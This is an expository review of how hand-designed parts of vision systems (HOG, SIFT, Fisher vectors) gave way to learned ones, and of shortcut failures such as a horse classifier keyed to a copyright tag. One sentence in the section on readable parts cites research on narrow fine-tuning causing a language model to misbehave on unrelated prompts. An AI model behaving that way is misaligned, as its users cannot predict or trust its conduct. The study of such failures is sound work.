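# Replacing hand-designed machine learning components with learned ones: the record so far

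## Hand-designed parts, learned parts, and how to measure the difference

Machine learning programs get part of their behaviour from examples. A spam filter can learn from thousands of sorted messages which words suggest that a new one is spam. People still write some parts of these programs by hand, but that share has shrunk over the history of the field. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described a recurring sequence in which researchers first try to program a whole system by hand, then hand-code some components and let an algorithm learn how to use them, and finally learn the entire system once data and computing power allow. Clune's clearest example is computer vision, where the last step began around 2012.

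Clune expected the trend toward learned parts to reach machine learning itself, and thought it would probably end in a machine whose inner workings people do not understand. The hand-built alternative also looked hard to debug, because Clune pictured dozens or hundreds of interacting modules, many of them black boxes. It is therefore an open question whether developers who replace hand-designed parts with learned ones lose the ability to foresee failures and fix them. Here, a *hand-designed component* is a part of a machine learning system whose behaviour a person specified directly, such as a formula, a rule or a fixed list. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour came from training on data or from automated search against a score. A *substitution* replaces a hand-designed component with a learned one to do the same job.

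### The parts of a photo classifier

A photo classifier is a program that determines whether a photo shows, say, a motorbike. Data selection is the choice of example photos used to build it. Features are the numbers the program uses to describe a photo, since raw pixels are hard to compare usefully. The architecture is the set of steps in the computation, including their order and size. The objective is a formula that scores the program's outputs on the examples. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the program's numbers, called weights, to improve that score.

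Training repeats three steps many times. The program processes a batch of examples, the objective turns the outputs into a single number, and the optimizer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves that number. Training can also change properties that the objective leaves out, but only as a side effect.

A good score on the training examples proves little, because a program can memorize them. Developers therefore hold back a test set, which plays no part in training, and often a validation set too, on which they compare settings beforehand. A test score forecasts performance in use only as far as the photos in use resemble the test photos. Everingham, Zisserman and colleagues, in *The 2005 PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge*, showed how much hangs on that condition. Their contest had one test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training photos, and another,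 collected from Google Images, with more variety in scale, pose and obstruction. Across four kinds of object the best scores ran from 0.917 to 0.977 on the first and from 0.720 to 0.798 on the second. (The score is the accuracy at the setting where false alarms and misses balance.)

The entry by Jianguo Zhang and Cordelia Schmid of the French institute INRIA did best on the varied photos, and it shows which parts people designed by hand in 2005. The organizers had picked the photos by eye, throwing out near-duplicates and any object they judged unrecognizable; 214 of the training and validation photos showed motorbikes and 84 showed people. Zhang and Schmid's program located corners and blobs in each photo with two hand-designed detectors. It described each spot with SIFT, a formula that records how brightness changes in eight directions over a 4-by-4 grid, giving 128 numbers. A clustering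 algorithm sorted a sample of these descriptions into 1,000 "visual words", and the program counted how often each word occurred in each photo. From these counts, a support vector machine learned to separate motorbike photos from the rest. This standard method looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of examples. The program learned the vocabulary and the final weights from data, and people specified everything else.

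By 2026 the features had moved to the learned side. A fair counterpart is a vision network from Meta that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, described. They began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. An earlier network, DINOv2, turned each image into a list of numbers, a clustering algorithm grouped the lists, and a sampling procedure drew from the groups so as to balance them, which left 1,689 million images. The developers added images similar to those in chosen reference collections, and some public datasets whole. They set the architecture by hand, at 40 blocks and 6.7 billion weights, picked a well-known optimizer called AdamW, and wrote an objective that fits on one line:

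L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 × L_Koleo

The first term rewards the network for describing different crops of one image consistently. The second rewards it for reconstructing its own description of masked patches, and the third spreads the descriptions of different images apart. This stage uses no labels. To get a photo classifier, developers freeze the network and train one more layer on labelled photos.

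| Part | Zhang and Schmid's classifier, 2005 | A DINOv3-style classifier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | By hand, photo by photo | Mixed: people choose the pool and method, an earlier network's features sort the images |
| Features | Hand-designed formula, with a learned vocabulary on top | Learned |
| Architecture | Hand-designed | Hand-designed |
| Objective | Hand-designed | Hand-designed |
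| Optimizer | Hand-designed | Hand-designed |
| Weights | Learned, for the final decision only | Learned, 6.7 billion of them |

Researchers were still working this way in October 2026. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, follows the public DINOv3 recipe with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 attention heads, all fixed before training. Other systems have dropped the separate vision network. Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examined, feeds patches of pixels straight into its language model.

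The parts that people still design by hand can also be replaced. AI agents now design machine learning methods, though so far they mostly rearrange human ideas. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), ten agent set-ups matched or beat the best human results, and 88% of the design choices in their best methods had already appeared in human work.

### Readable parts with unpredictable effects

A component is readable if a person can understand how it works by inspecting it. Its consequences are predictable if a person can say beforehand what will happen when it runs inside a system. Hand-designed parts are usually readable, but this does not guarantee that their consequences are predictable.

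Vision research gives the assumption little support. The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, is a hand-designed feature built from elementary arithmetic on brightness changes. Its designers, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, still had to run experiments to find out which steps mattered, as they reported in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. For the 2005 contest they also tested whether to treat a change from dark to light as different from a change from light to dark. The distinction helped with cars and motorbikes and hurt with people. The reason looks obvious in hindsight, since tyres are dark against light rims while clothes come in all colours. Another choice, between two ways of rescaling the numbers, made a marked difference for motorbikes alone, and Dalal and Triggs could only suspect that this had to do with the fine detail in wheels.

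As DINOv3 trained on its one-line objective, it kept getting better at classifying whole images. After about 200,000 steps, however, it got worse at segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object, and it eventually fell below its early level. Nothing in the formula shows that this would happen. Siméoni and colleagues knew of a milder form of the problem from earlier training runs.

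A training set can also be easy to read and still have surprising effects. Developers who fine-tune a language model by training it further on a small dataset have generally expected to change its behaviour on that task and little else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concerns cases where narrow fine-tuning instead produces misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Social media companies have had a similar problem with ranking rules that are little more than a short list of weights on likes and comments, because the effects depend on how millions of people respond.

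A classifier's decisions can be hard to explain even when its parts are readable. Everingham and colleagues could inspect every formula in the 2005 entries, yet for nearly all of them they found it hard to tell which regions of a photo the classifier was using. They suspected that the classifiers were relying on regularities in the background. Researchers later supported this suspicion when they found that a horse classifier built on hand-designed features relied on a copyright tag.

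A learned part can also be predictable without being readable. A classifier's test score is enough to forecast how often it will fail on more photos from the same pool, even if nobody understands its weights, but not how it will fail.

### Measuring anticipation, diagnosis and repair

*Anticipation* means naming a kind of failure before anyone sees it in use. To measure it, developers would list the failures they expect, lock the list, and later score it against the failures that occur. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes much the same standard for claims to understand a network. Such a claim should yield predictions and be judged by whether they succeed.

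Hospital studies show how this scoring works. Many hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process step by step and lists what could go wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two teams' lists of possible failures in the use of two antibiotics with 22 recorded incidents. The lists covered 13 of them, or 59%. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident on record. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found that a radiotherapy team's 36 listed failures accounted for 25 of 38 incidents. Both studies used incidents that staff had already recorded, which the teams may have remembered when making their lists, so neither is a true test of forecasting.

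Both percentages also depend on how broadly a team words its list. Gilmore and Rowbottom note that their team entered "undeliverable plan" as one failure although it could have many separate causes. A list with the single entry "something goes wrong" would score 100%. A usable measure must therefore fix the level of detail in advance and count the predicted failures that never occur.

*Diagnosis* means tracing an observed failure to its cause, and the natural measure is the time it takes. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues gave 12 software professionals 27 real bugs from two widely used C programs. Participants reported needing an average of 32 minutes to explain a bug and 16 to patch it. These times are meaningful because the explanations could be checked, and on average 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same one.

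Checking a diagnosis is harder with learned components because a network has no faulty line of code to find. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* discusses a translation system with a gender error that could arise because the system responds to gender directly or because it uses the person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations are reproducible, and they differ only in what they predict for unfamiliar inputs. If we measure only the time taken to reach the first plausible explanation, we would therefore record a fast diagnosis that may be wrong.

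*Repair* means a change that removes a failure without creating a comparable new one. A debugging questionnaire from Saarland University similarly asks for a fixed program that is "at least as correct" as before. A patch can remove the symptom without meeting this standard. Böhme and colleagues found that 97% of 290 patches passed the test that had exposed the bug, but only 63% passed code review. Of the 108 that failed review, 60 broke something that had worked, 22 fixed the bug only in part, and 19 treated a symptom.

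These were professionals working on ordinary code, so a perfect repair record is the wrong baseline for learned components. Fixes also fail in large, mature projects. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, studied faulty fixes in four operating systems, and Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, followed cases where the fix for one bug introduced another. Evaluations should measure the share of fixes that still hold after a set period, and check that everything that worked before still works.

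Learned systems can pass such a check. To reverse the decline in segmentation performance, Siméoni and colleagues added a term to the objective. It compares all pairs of patches in an image and pulls their pattern of similarities back towards that of an earlier snapshot of the network. Segmentation and similar tasks improved within 10,000 steps and most whole-image benchmarks changed only slightly, so by those benchmarks the added term counts as a repair.

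### What a fair comparison needs

To find out how a substitution affected these three abilities, a company would run the old and new components on the same task during the same months, keep the rest of the system the same, and randomly assign users to one or the other. Before launch, each development team would write down the failures it expected. The same number of inspectors would then examine each version for the same number of hours, and both teams would get the same amount of time to trace and fix the failures the inspectors found.

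Some studies have used parts of this design. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of steps on their raw image pool and on their curated mixture. Accuracy on a species-recognition benchmark was 70.1% with the raw pool and 87.0% with the curated mixture, and because only the data differed, the gain can be attributed to the data. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) attributes its gains to a new objective, but on weaker evidence. Its model matched or beat competing models trained on more elaborately curated data, which makes the inference reasonable, but the models differed in both data and objective.

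The 2005 contest also compared learned features with hand-designed ones. In the task of locating objects, France Telecom entered a convolutional network, which learns its features from pixels, and Dalal and Triggs entered HOG, which is hand-designed. Both used the same training photos. On a precision score where 1 is perfect, the network won on motorbikes by 0.729 to 0.490 and lost on cars by 0.353 to 0.613. But effort was uneven, because Dalal and Triggs ran out of time to tune the window size for motorbikes. A larger window later brought them level with the two best entries. The contest scored only accuracy, so its results don't show which team could better foresee or fix its failures.

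When a substitution happens in a live product, several things usually change at once. The new system is more capable, so people give it harder work. Everingham and colleagues set up their contest because programs had become too good for the older photo collections. Harder work can raise the error rate a lot even when the method stays the same. Zhang and Schmid's method scored 0.964 for motorbikes on the easier photos and 0.798 on the varied ones, so its error rate rose from 3.6% to 20.2%. A better system also attracts more users, and a widely used one attracts more journalists, academics and auditors who look for faults.

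Suppose an old system had 10 known failures in 1 million uses and its replacement has 100 in 100 million. The number of known failures has risen tenfold even though the failure rate has fallen tenfold, from one in 100,000 uses to one in a million.

Even the rate covers only failures that somebody noticed:

known failures = uses × true failure rate × share noticed

The same published counts could mean that the true failure rate fell or rose, depending on what share of each system's failures inspectors caught. If they caught a tenth of the old system's failures and half of the new one's, the true rate fell fiftyfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 500,000. If they caught half of the old system's failures and only a hundredth of the new one's, the true rate rose fivefold, from one in 50,000 to one in 10,000. A study comparing the two systems should therefore be designed to inspect both equally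 closely.

The share of failures that developers anticipated can fall even when the failure rate also falls. Suppose the old system's developers had listed in advance the kinds of failure behind 6 of their 10 cases, and the new system's developers had done so for 30 of their 100. The share anticipated would have dropped from 60% to 30%, although known failures per use fell tenfold. An investigator could detect that drop only with the lists that both teams wrote before launch.

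## Hand-engineered vision features and their failures, 1999 to 2012

Most vision researchers designed their features by hand from 1999, when David Lowe published SIFT, until 2012, when learned networks began to outperform them. If readable parts make failures easier to foresee and fix, the systems built in those years should provide evidence of it.

### From pixels to HOG

HOG describes a region of a photo by the directions of the edges in it. The University of Maryland lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)* give the arithmetic for a 64-by-128-pixel window, the size Dalal and Triggs used for people standing upright.

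The program first measures how brightness changes at each pixel. It subtracts the brightness of the left-hand neighbour from that of the right-hand one to get g_x, and does the same vertically to get g_y. These two numbers give the gradient, which has a strength and a direction:

strength = √(g_x² + g_y²), direction = arctan(g_y / g_x)

If brightness changes by 30 across and 40 down, the strength is 50 and the direction is about 53 degrees.

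Next the program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 cells across and 16 down. Each cell has nine bins, one for every 20 degrees of direction, and each pixel adds its strength to the bin for its direction. In the simplest version, the pixel in the example adds 50 to the bin for 40 to 60 degrees. The bins cover only 180 degrees because the version for detecting people ignores whether an edge runs from dark to light or light to dark. The totals also don't record where in the cell an edge was.

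Finally, the program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2. Each block holds 36 numbers, and the program divides each number by the square root of the sum of their squares, plus a small constant. This step is called block normalization. Doubling a photo's contrast doubles every gradient and almost doubles the divisor, so the result barely changes. Neighboring blocks start one cell apart, which gives 7 positions across and 15 down, so the finished description has 7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

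A linear classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the results. To find people in a photo, a detector computes this sum for windows across the image, at several sizes, and reports the windows with high totals.

### Fisher vectors

HOG suits objects with a stable outline. To decide whether a photo contains a horse somewhere, researchers more often pooled many small descriptions, as Zhang and Schmid did when they counted visual words. A Fisher vector is a richer version of that count. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, set out the construction. A fitting procedure first summarizes the SIFT descriptors from the training photos as a set of overlapping clouds (Gaussian distributions). Cloud k has a centre μ_k, a spread σ_k and a share π_k of the descriptors. For each descriptor l in a new photo, the program computes γ_k(l), the probability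 that l belongs to cloud k, and then its weighted distance from the centre:

γ_k(l) × (l − μ_k) / (σ_k √π_k)

Two similar formulas cover the membership and the spread around the centre. The program averages all these values over the photo. The Fisher vector records how many descriptors lie near a visual word, as a plain count would, and also the direction in which they tend to differ from it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues tested a typical classifier of this kind in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The classifier compressed each SIFT descriptor to 80 numbers, used 256 clouds, and repeated the calculation for eight regions of the photo (the whole, three strips and four quarters), producing roughly 330,000 numbers per photo. A linear support vector machine then learned a weight for each number, separately for each kind of object. Although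 a person can follow every formula in this chain, there are too many weights to follow at once.

### False alarms that made sense in HOG

Detectors built on HOG made mistakes that people couldn't explain by looking at the photo. One of the best detectors, the deformable parts model of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, compared HOG descriptions of a whole object and its parts with learned templates. On photos from the 2007 PASCAL VOC contest, it marked a patch of water as a car, buses as chairs and cherries as people. Researchers disagreed about whether to blame the features, the training photos or the learning algorithm.

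Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, turned HOG descriptions back into pictures. HOG has no exact inverse because many images produce the same numbers, so they learned about 1,000 pairs of building blocks from about a million examples. Each pair links a small piece of image to its HOG description. To invert a new description, their program finds a mixture of a few HOG blocks that approximates it, then mixes the matching pieces of image in the same proportions.

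Vondrick and colleagues turned the features of the detector's highest-scoring false alarms back into images, and the images looked like cars, chairs and people. The classifier had received features much like those of real objects, so its answers were reasonable given its input. They concluded that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove these errors. In a longer version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), they limited the conclusion to "these particular failures", since detectors also go wrong in other ways.

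They also tested how well people could recognize objects from HOG features. Online workers looked at inversions of 2,000 windows, each containing an object, and chose among 20 categories. The workers were right 38% of the time with the best inversion method and 19% with the standard HOG diagram, which draws the edge directions as small strokes. Guessing would give 5%. Doctoral students in computer vision did only slightly better than the workers on the standard diagrams, at 23%.

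In another experiment, workers did the detector's job. The researchers collected about 5,000 windows per category that the deformable parts model had scored highly, about a fifth of which contained the object, and had 25 workers judge the HOG picture of each window. If the learning algorithm had been the weak point, the workers should have beaten the model easily. They tied with it on cars, did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people, and had the clearest advantage on cats. When they saw the original photos of the chair windows, they were almost perfect.

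This is good evidence that HOG throws away information a detector needs, but weaker evidence that the detector had reached HOG's limit, because the workers saw a reconstruction and not the HOG numbers. A much slower inversion method, which ran for days, recovered finer detail. The building blocks used in the inversion also fill in what photos usually contain. A colour version often got grass and sky right, although HOG doesn't explicitly encode colour, so part of the "car" in the water may have come from the inversion. Later results still support the diagnosis, since by 2015 Vondrick and colleagues could point out that recent progress had come from richer features.

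Some of HOG's limits follow from deliberate design choices. In a photo of a man in a dark room, inverting the HOG features reveals a wall, a lamp post and a chair that are invisible to the eye. Block normalization explains this, since it boosts faint edges in dark areas, and it also helps a detector cope with changes in lighting. The readable formula helped with diagnosis here, because an engineer can name the step responsible and its purpose. The problem was harder to repair, because Dalal and Triggs had found good normalization important for accuracy, so removing it would probably have replaced one kind of failure with another. Vondrick and colleagues also did not change single steps to see which false alarms disappeared, so they traced the errors to HOG as a whole rather than to a particular step.

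### Early warnings about the training photos

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) examined image datasets as a source of failures in computer vision. They trained a classifier on hand-designed features to tell which of 12 well-known collections a photo came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even on cropped photos of cars from five collections, the classifier identified the correct collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars.

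They then trained car and person recognizers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a program ranks images with the object above images without it. The average score for deciding whether a photo contained a car fell from 53.4% on the collection used for training to 27.5% on the others. The average for locating cars with HOG and a linear classifier fell from 72.4% to 44.8%. The size of the drop varied widely with the training collection. A HOG detector trained on Caltech-101 dropped from 100% to 22.2%, while one trained on PASCAL VOC only dropped from 62.1% to 59.4%. Both detectors used the same feature formula, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the formula alone.

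Torralba and Efros also predicted a specific failure before anyone had demonstrated it. Photos of boats nearly always show water, so a boat classifier might respond to the water and ignore the boat. They proposed testing this by adding many photos of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, but left the test for later. In 2015, Bach and colleagues found exactly this behaviour in a Fisher vector classifier.

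Adding data from another collection was an inefficient way to improve a detector. Torralba and Efros estimated that one car from a collection called LabelMe was worth only 0.26 of a PASCAL car for training when the test photos came from PASCAL. A modest improvement on a detector trained with 1,250 PASCAL cars would have taken about 50,000 LabelMe cars. The differences between collections outlasted hand-designed features. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2025), neural networks identified which of three large modern collections a photo came from 84.7% of the time.

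### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photos and 20 categories. The average precision for horses was almost the same, 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network, even though the two worked differently.

The researchers examined individual decisions with relevance maps, which show how much each part of a photo contributed to a score. The method starts from the score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation. At each stage it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

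R_i = sum over j of R_j × z_ij / (total of all contributions to j)

Here z_ij is what input i contributed to unit j, and R_j is the relevance that j has already received. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the first input gets 4 and the second gets 2. Each split preserves the total, so the values for all the pixels add up to the original score. To check that the maps were meaningful, Bach and colleagues scrambled the regions of a photo in order of relevance, and the Fisher vector classifier's score fell faster than it did with a random order.

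The relevance maps were blurrier for the hand-designed system. A SIFT descriptor summarizes a whole patch in a histogram, so the method can only spread the descriptor's relevance evenly over the patch. In a network, the method can trace relevance through individual connections down to the pixels.

For some horse photos, the Fisher vector map was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photos in both the training and test sets had such a tag, so the test score did not reveal that the classifier was relying on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photo, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected one. The network's map for the original photo highlighted the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed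 when they removed the tag.

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the photos came from the website Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright mark. Neither the organizers nor the contestants noticed for many years. The classifier's formulas contain nothing about these marks. The failure came from weights learned from the photos, so readable features did not make the trained classifier predictable.

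Other categories had similar problems. For boats, the relevance was mostly on the water, as Torralba and Efros had feared, and the boats often counted as evidence against the label "boat". The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of the wool, while the network used the outline. Here the scores did differ, at 49.58% for the Fisher vector classifier and 74.04% for the network.

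### Clustering the maps, and a failure in the network

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues built spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps for a whole category into groups. It shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid, links it to the most similar maps, and looks for groups with many links inside and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix that encodes the links indicate the number of groups. Completely separate groups each produce an eigenvalue of zero, and nearly separate ones produce values close to zero, followed by a jump to larger values.

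The procedure found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another it relied on wooden hurdles from show jumping. The other two groups contained photos with the tag, upright photos in one and wide photos in the other. Clustering the photos themselves did not separate these groups.

The same procedure exposed a fault in the network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye. The network needs square images, so they had padded each photo by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds strips of plain blue, and a small group of aeroplane maps had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. When the researchers filled the strips with random noise instead, the score for "aeroplane" fell. When they added plain sky-blue strips to photos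 without aeroplanes, it tended to rise. The network had learned to use the strips, though it did not depend mainly on them. The padding was a hand-written step and common practice in the field, but its effect surprised the researchers who had chosen it.

The comparison between the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of hand-designed features, because their training data also differed. The network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel", and then fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier had only the small 2007 training set. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network's broader training helped it classify photos without relying on the tag. They also suspect that the Fisher vector classifier's use of separate sets of numbers for different regions of the photo contributed to the problem. This design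 generally raises accuracy, but it also makes it easy to learn a weight for something that always appears in the same corner. Researchers have since found many shortcuts in learned features too.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested changing the training data and the padding but did not report retraining either classifier. Cropping the tags out of the training photos would be easy, but it might not be enough, because the hurdles would remain and a retrained classifier could rely on them more heavily.

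## Learned vision features and the shortcuts found in them, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 a network that learned its features from pixels beat every entry with hand-designed features in the main image classification contest. Within two years almost every team had switched to learned features, and error rates fell sharply. Researchers also began to find *shortcuts* in the learned features, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not where the system is used.

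### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photos that online workers labelled by hand. From 2010, its organizers ran an annual contest on about 1.2 million of these photos, in 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that every team used the same training photos and the same test set. A photo labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, so each program could name five objects. The organizers counted an error only when none of the five matched the label.

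Hand-designed features had stopped improving by 2012, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the official history of the ImageNet contest. The 2010 winner used SIFT and a second hand-designed descriptor and had an error rate of 28.2%. The 2011 winner used Fisher vectors and reached 25.8%. In 2012 the best entry with Fisher vectors had an error rate of 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won that year with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, that had an error rate of 16.4%. When programs also had to locate the object, AlexNet's error rate was 34.2% and the next best was 50.0%.

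AlexNet replaced the feature formulas with many small grids of weights set by training. HOG's horizontal brightness comparison amounts to a single grid with the fixed weights −1, 0 and 1. A convolutional network does similar arithmetic as it slides each grid across the photo, and later layers apply more grids to the results of earlier ones. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and people still chose the number and size of its layers.

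Learned features alone do not explain the fall in error. A convolutional network had already been tested against HOG in 2005, with mixed results. By 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues had over a million training photos and fast graphics processors. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

In 2013 the vast majority of entries to the ImageNet contest used convolutional networks. The winning company, Clarifai, cut the error rate to 11.7%. It chose its architectures using a technique for visualizing what a network's layers respond to, so inspecting learned features was already useful to developers. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's rate of about 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organizers retired the classification contest.

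### Solutions that pass the test and fail elsewhere

Low error on a test set does not show which cues a network uses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures that had seemed unrelated come from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the ordinary test set but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. They grouped the rules a network could learn by how widely each one works. Some rules fit only the training examples. Others, including shortcuts, also work on a test set drawn from the same pool. A few of those, including the rule the developers intended, still work on the systematically different data.

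"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and checking the location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

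Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the right cue. People know this from experience, but the network has only the examples, its architecture and its training procedure. Developers who have thought of a shortcut can sometimes exclude it by hand through their choice of architecture. Geirhos and colleagues used a network that connects every pixel to every unit in the first layer, and they noted that a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it usually contains the same regularities.

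### Why training favours cues that are easy to extract

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed that when two cues both predict the label, a network often fails to rely on the more accurate one. They distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

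They built artificial datasets in which they could set both properties. Each example starts from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue that the network should rely on more. The sign of each number usually matches the label. The researchers wrote both into an input of 100 values:

input = α_s × z_s × w_s + α_c × z_c × w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each cue appears. In one experiment the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which also relies partly on the shortcut. The networks relied on it more than this classifier did, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it.

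Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simple network with one nonlinear layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's strength and μ measures how far apart the cue places the two classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.282, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.036. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less accurate cue once that cue is about 24% stronger. The proof uses several approximations, so this threshold is only a rough guide for real networks.

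In images with two coloured objects, ResNet-18, a standard vision network, relied too much on the larger object even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photo than the object does, which may be why networks so often rely on them. When trained to recognize birds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Its accuracy on birds in misleading surroundings rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour.

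These experiments are the best evidence that the switch to deep networks made one kind of failure more likely, but they do not show that the older systems were safe. The older Fisher vector classifier relied on a source tag to recognize horses. Its last step was linear, but a long nonlinear calculation came before it.

### Texture or local shape

In 2019, seven years after AlexNet, Robert Geirhos and others tested whether networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used a program that combines the content of one image with the style of another to make, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly named the object with the matching shape, while the networks mostly named the one with the matching texture. This challenged many researchers' assumption that networks recognized objects by shape, as people do, with early layers finding edges and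 later ones assembling them into outlines. The finding became one of the best-known claims about how vision networks fail.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three problems with the experiment. The texture images also contained colour and fragments of shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area. The human participants answered by clicking icons showing silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

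Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 photos in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photo into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept most edges. Twenty people saw the same photos for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photos.

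| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, trained to match photos with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Reducing local shape hurt ResNet-50 with basic training far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the 2019 experiment had probably detected a reliance on small pieces of outline. Their evidence is weaker than the gap between 28% and 80% suggests, because by their own measurements the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network's performance more.

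Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, since every network received the same treatment. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% came from training. Some of the rise may reflect practice, because modern training often hides or distorts parts of photos in ways that resemble shuffling. Still, training could change how much the networks relied on local cues, so this reliance was not a fixed property of convolutional networks. The results also varied by field. Networks for satellite images did rely heavily on texture, and many medical networks relied on colour.

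### Pneumonia and hospital tokens

A shortcut matters more when a doctor might act on the output. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff place on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

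Suppose two hospitals each supply scans of 1,000 patients, and 300 patients at the first have pneumonia but only 10 at the second. A program that uses only the token would give every scan from the first hospital a higher score than any scan from the second. If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random and break ties by a coin toss, the program would rank the sick patient higher 78% of the time. At a third hospital, where every scan carries the same token, it would do no better than chance, or 50%.

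Zech and colleagues found the problem by testing on scans from other hospitals, a check developers can run before releasing a product. Torralba and Efros had shown in 2011 that recognizers lose accuracy on photo collections they weren't trained on, so the general risk was well known, but the token was a surprise.

### Camera and compression traces

People can see a metal token once someone points it out, but other cues are practically invisible. JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, leaves slight traces in the pixels of most photos, as do the camera and its settings. Ramos and colleagues found in 2025 that these traces affect the output of widely used vision networks. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that this happens because photos of different subjects tend to come from different cameras and settings, so the traces help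 to predict the label.

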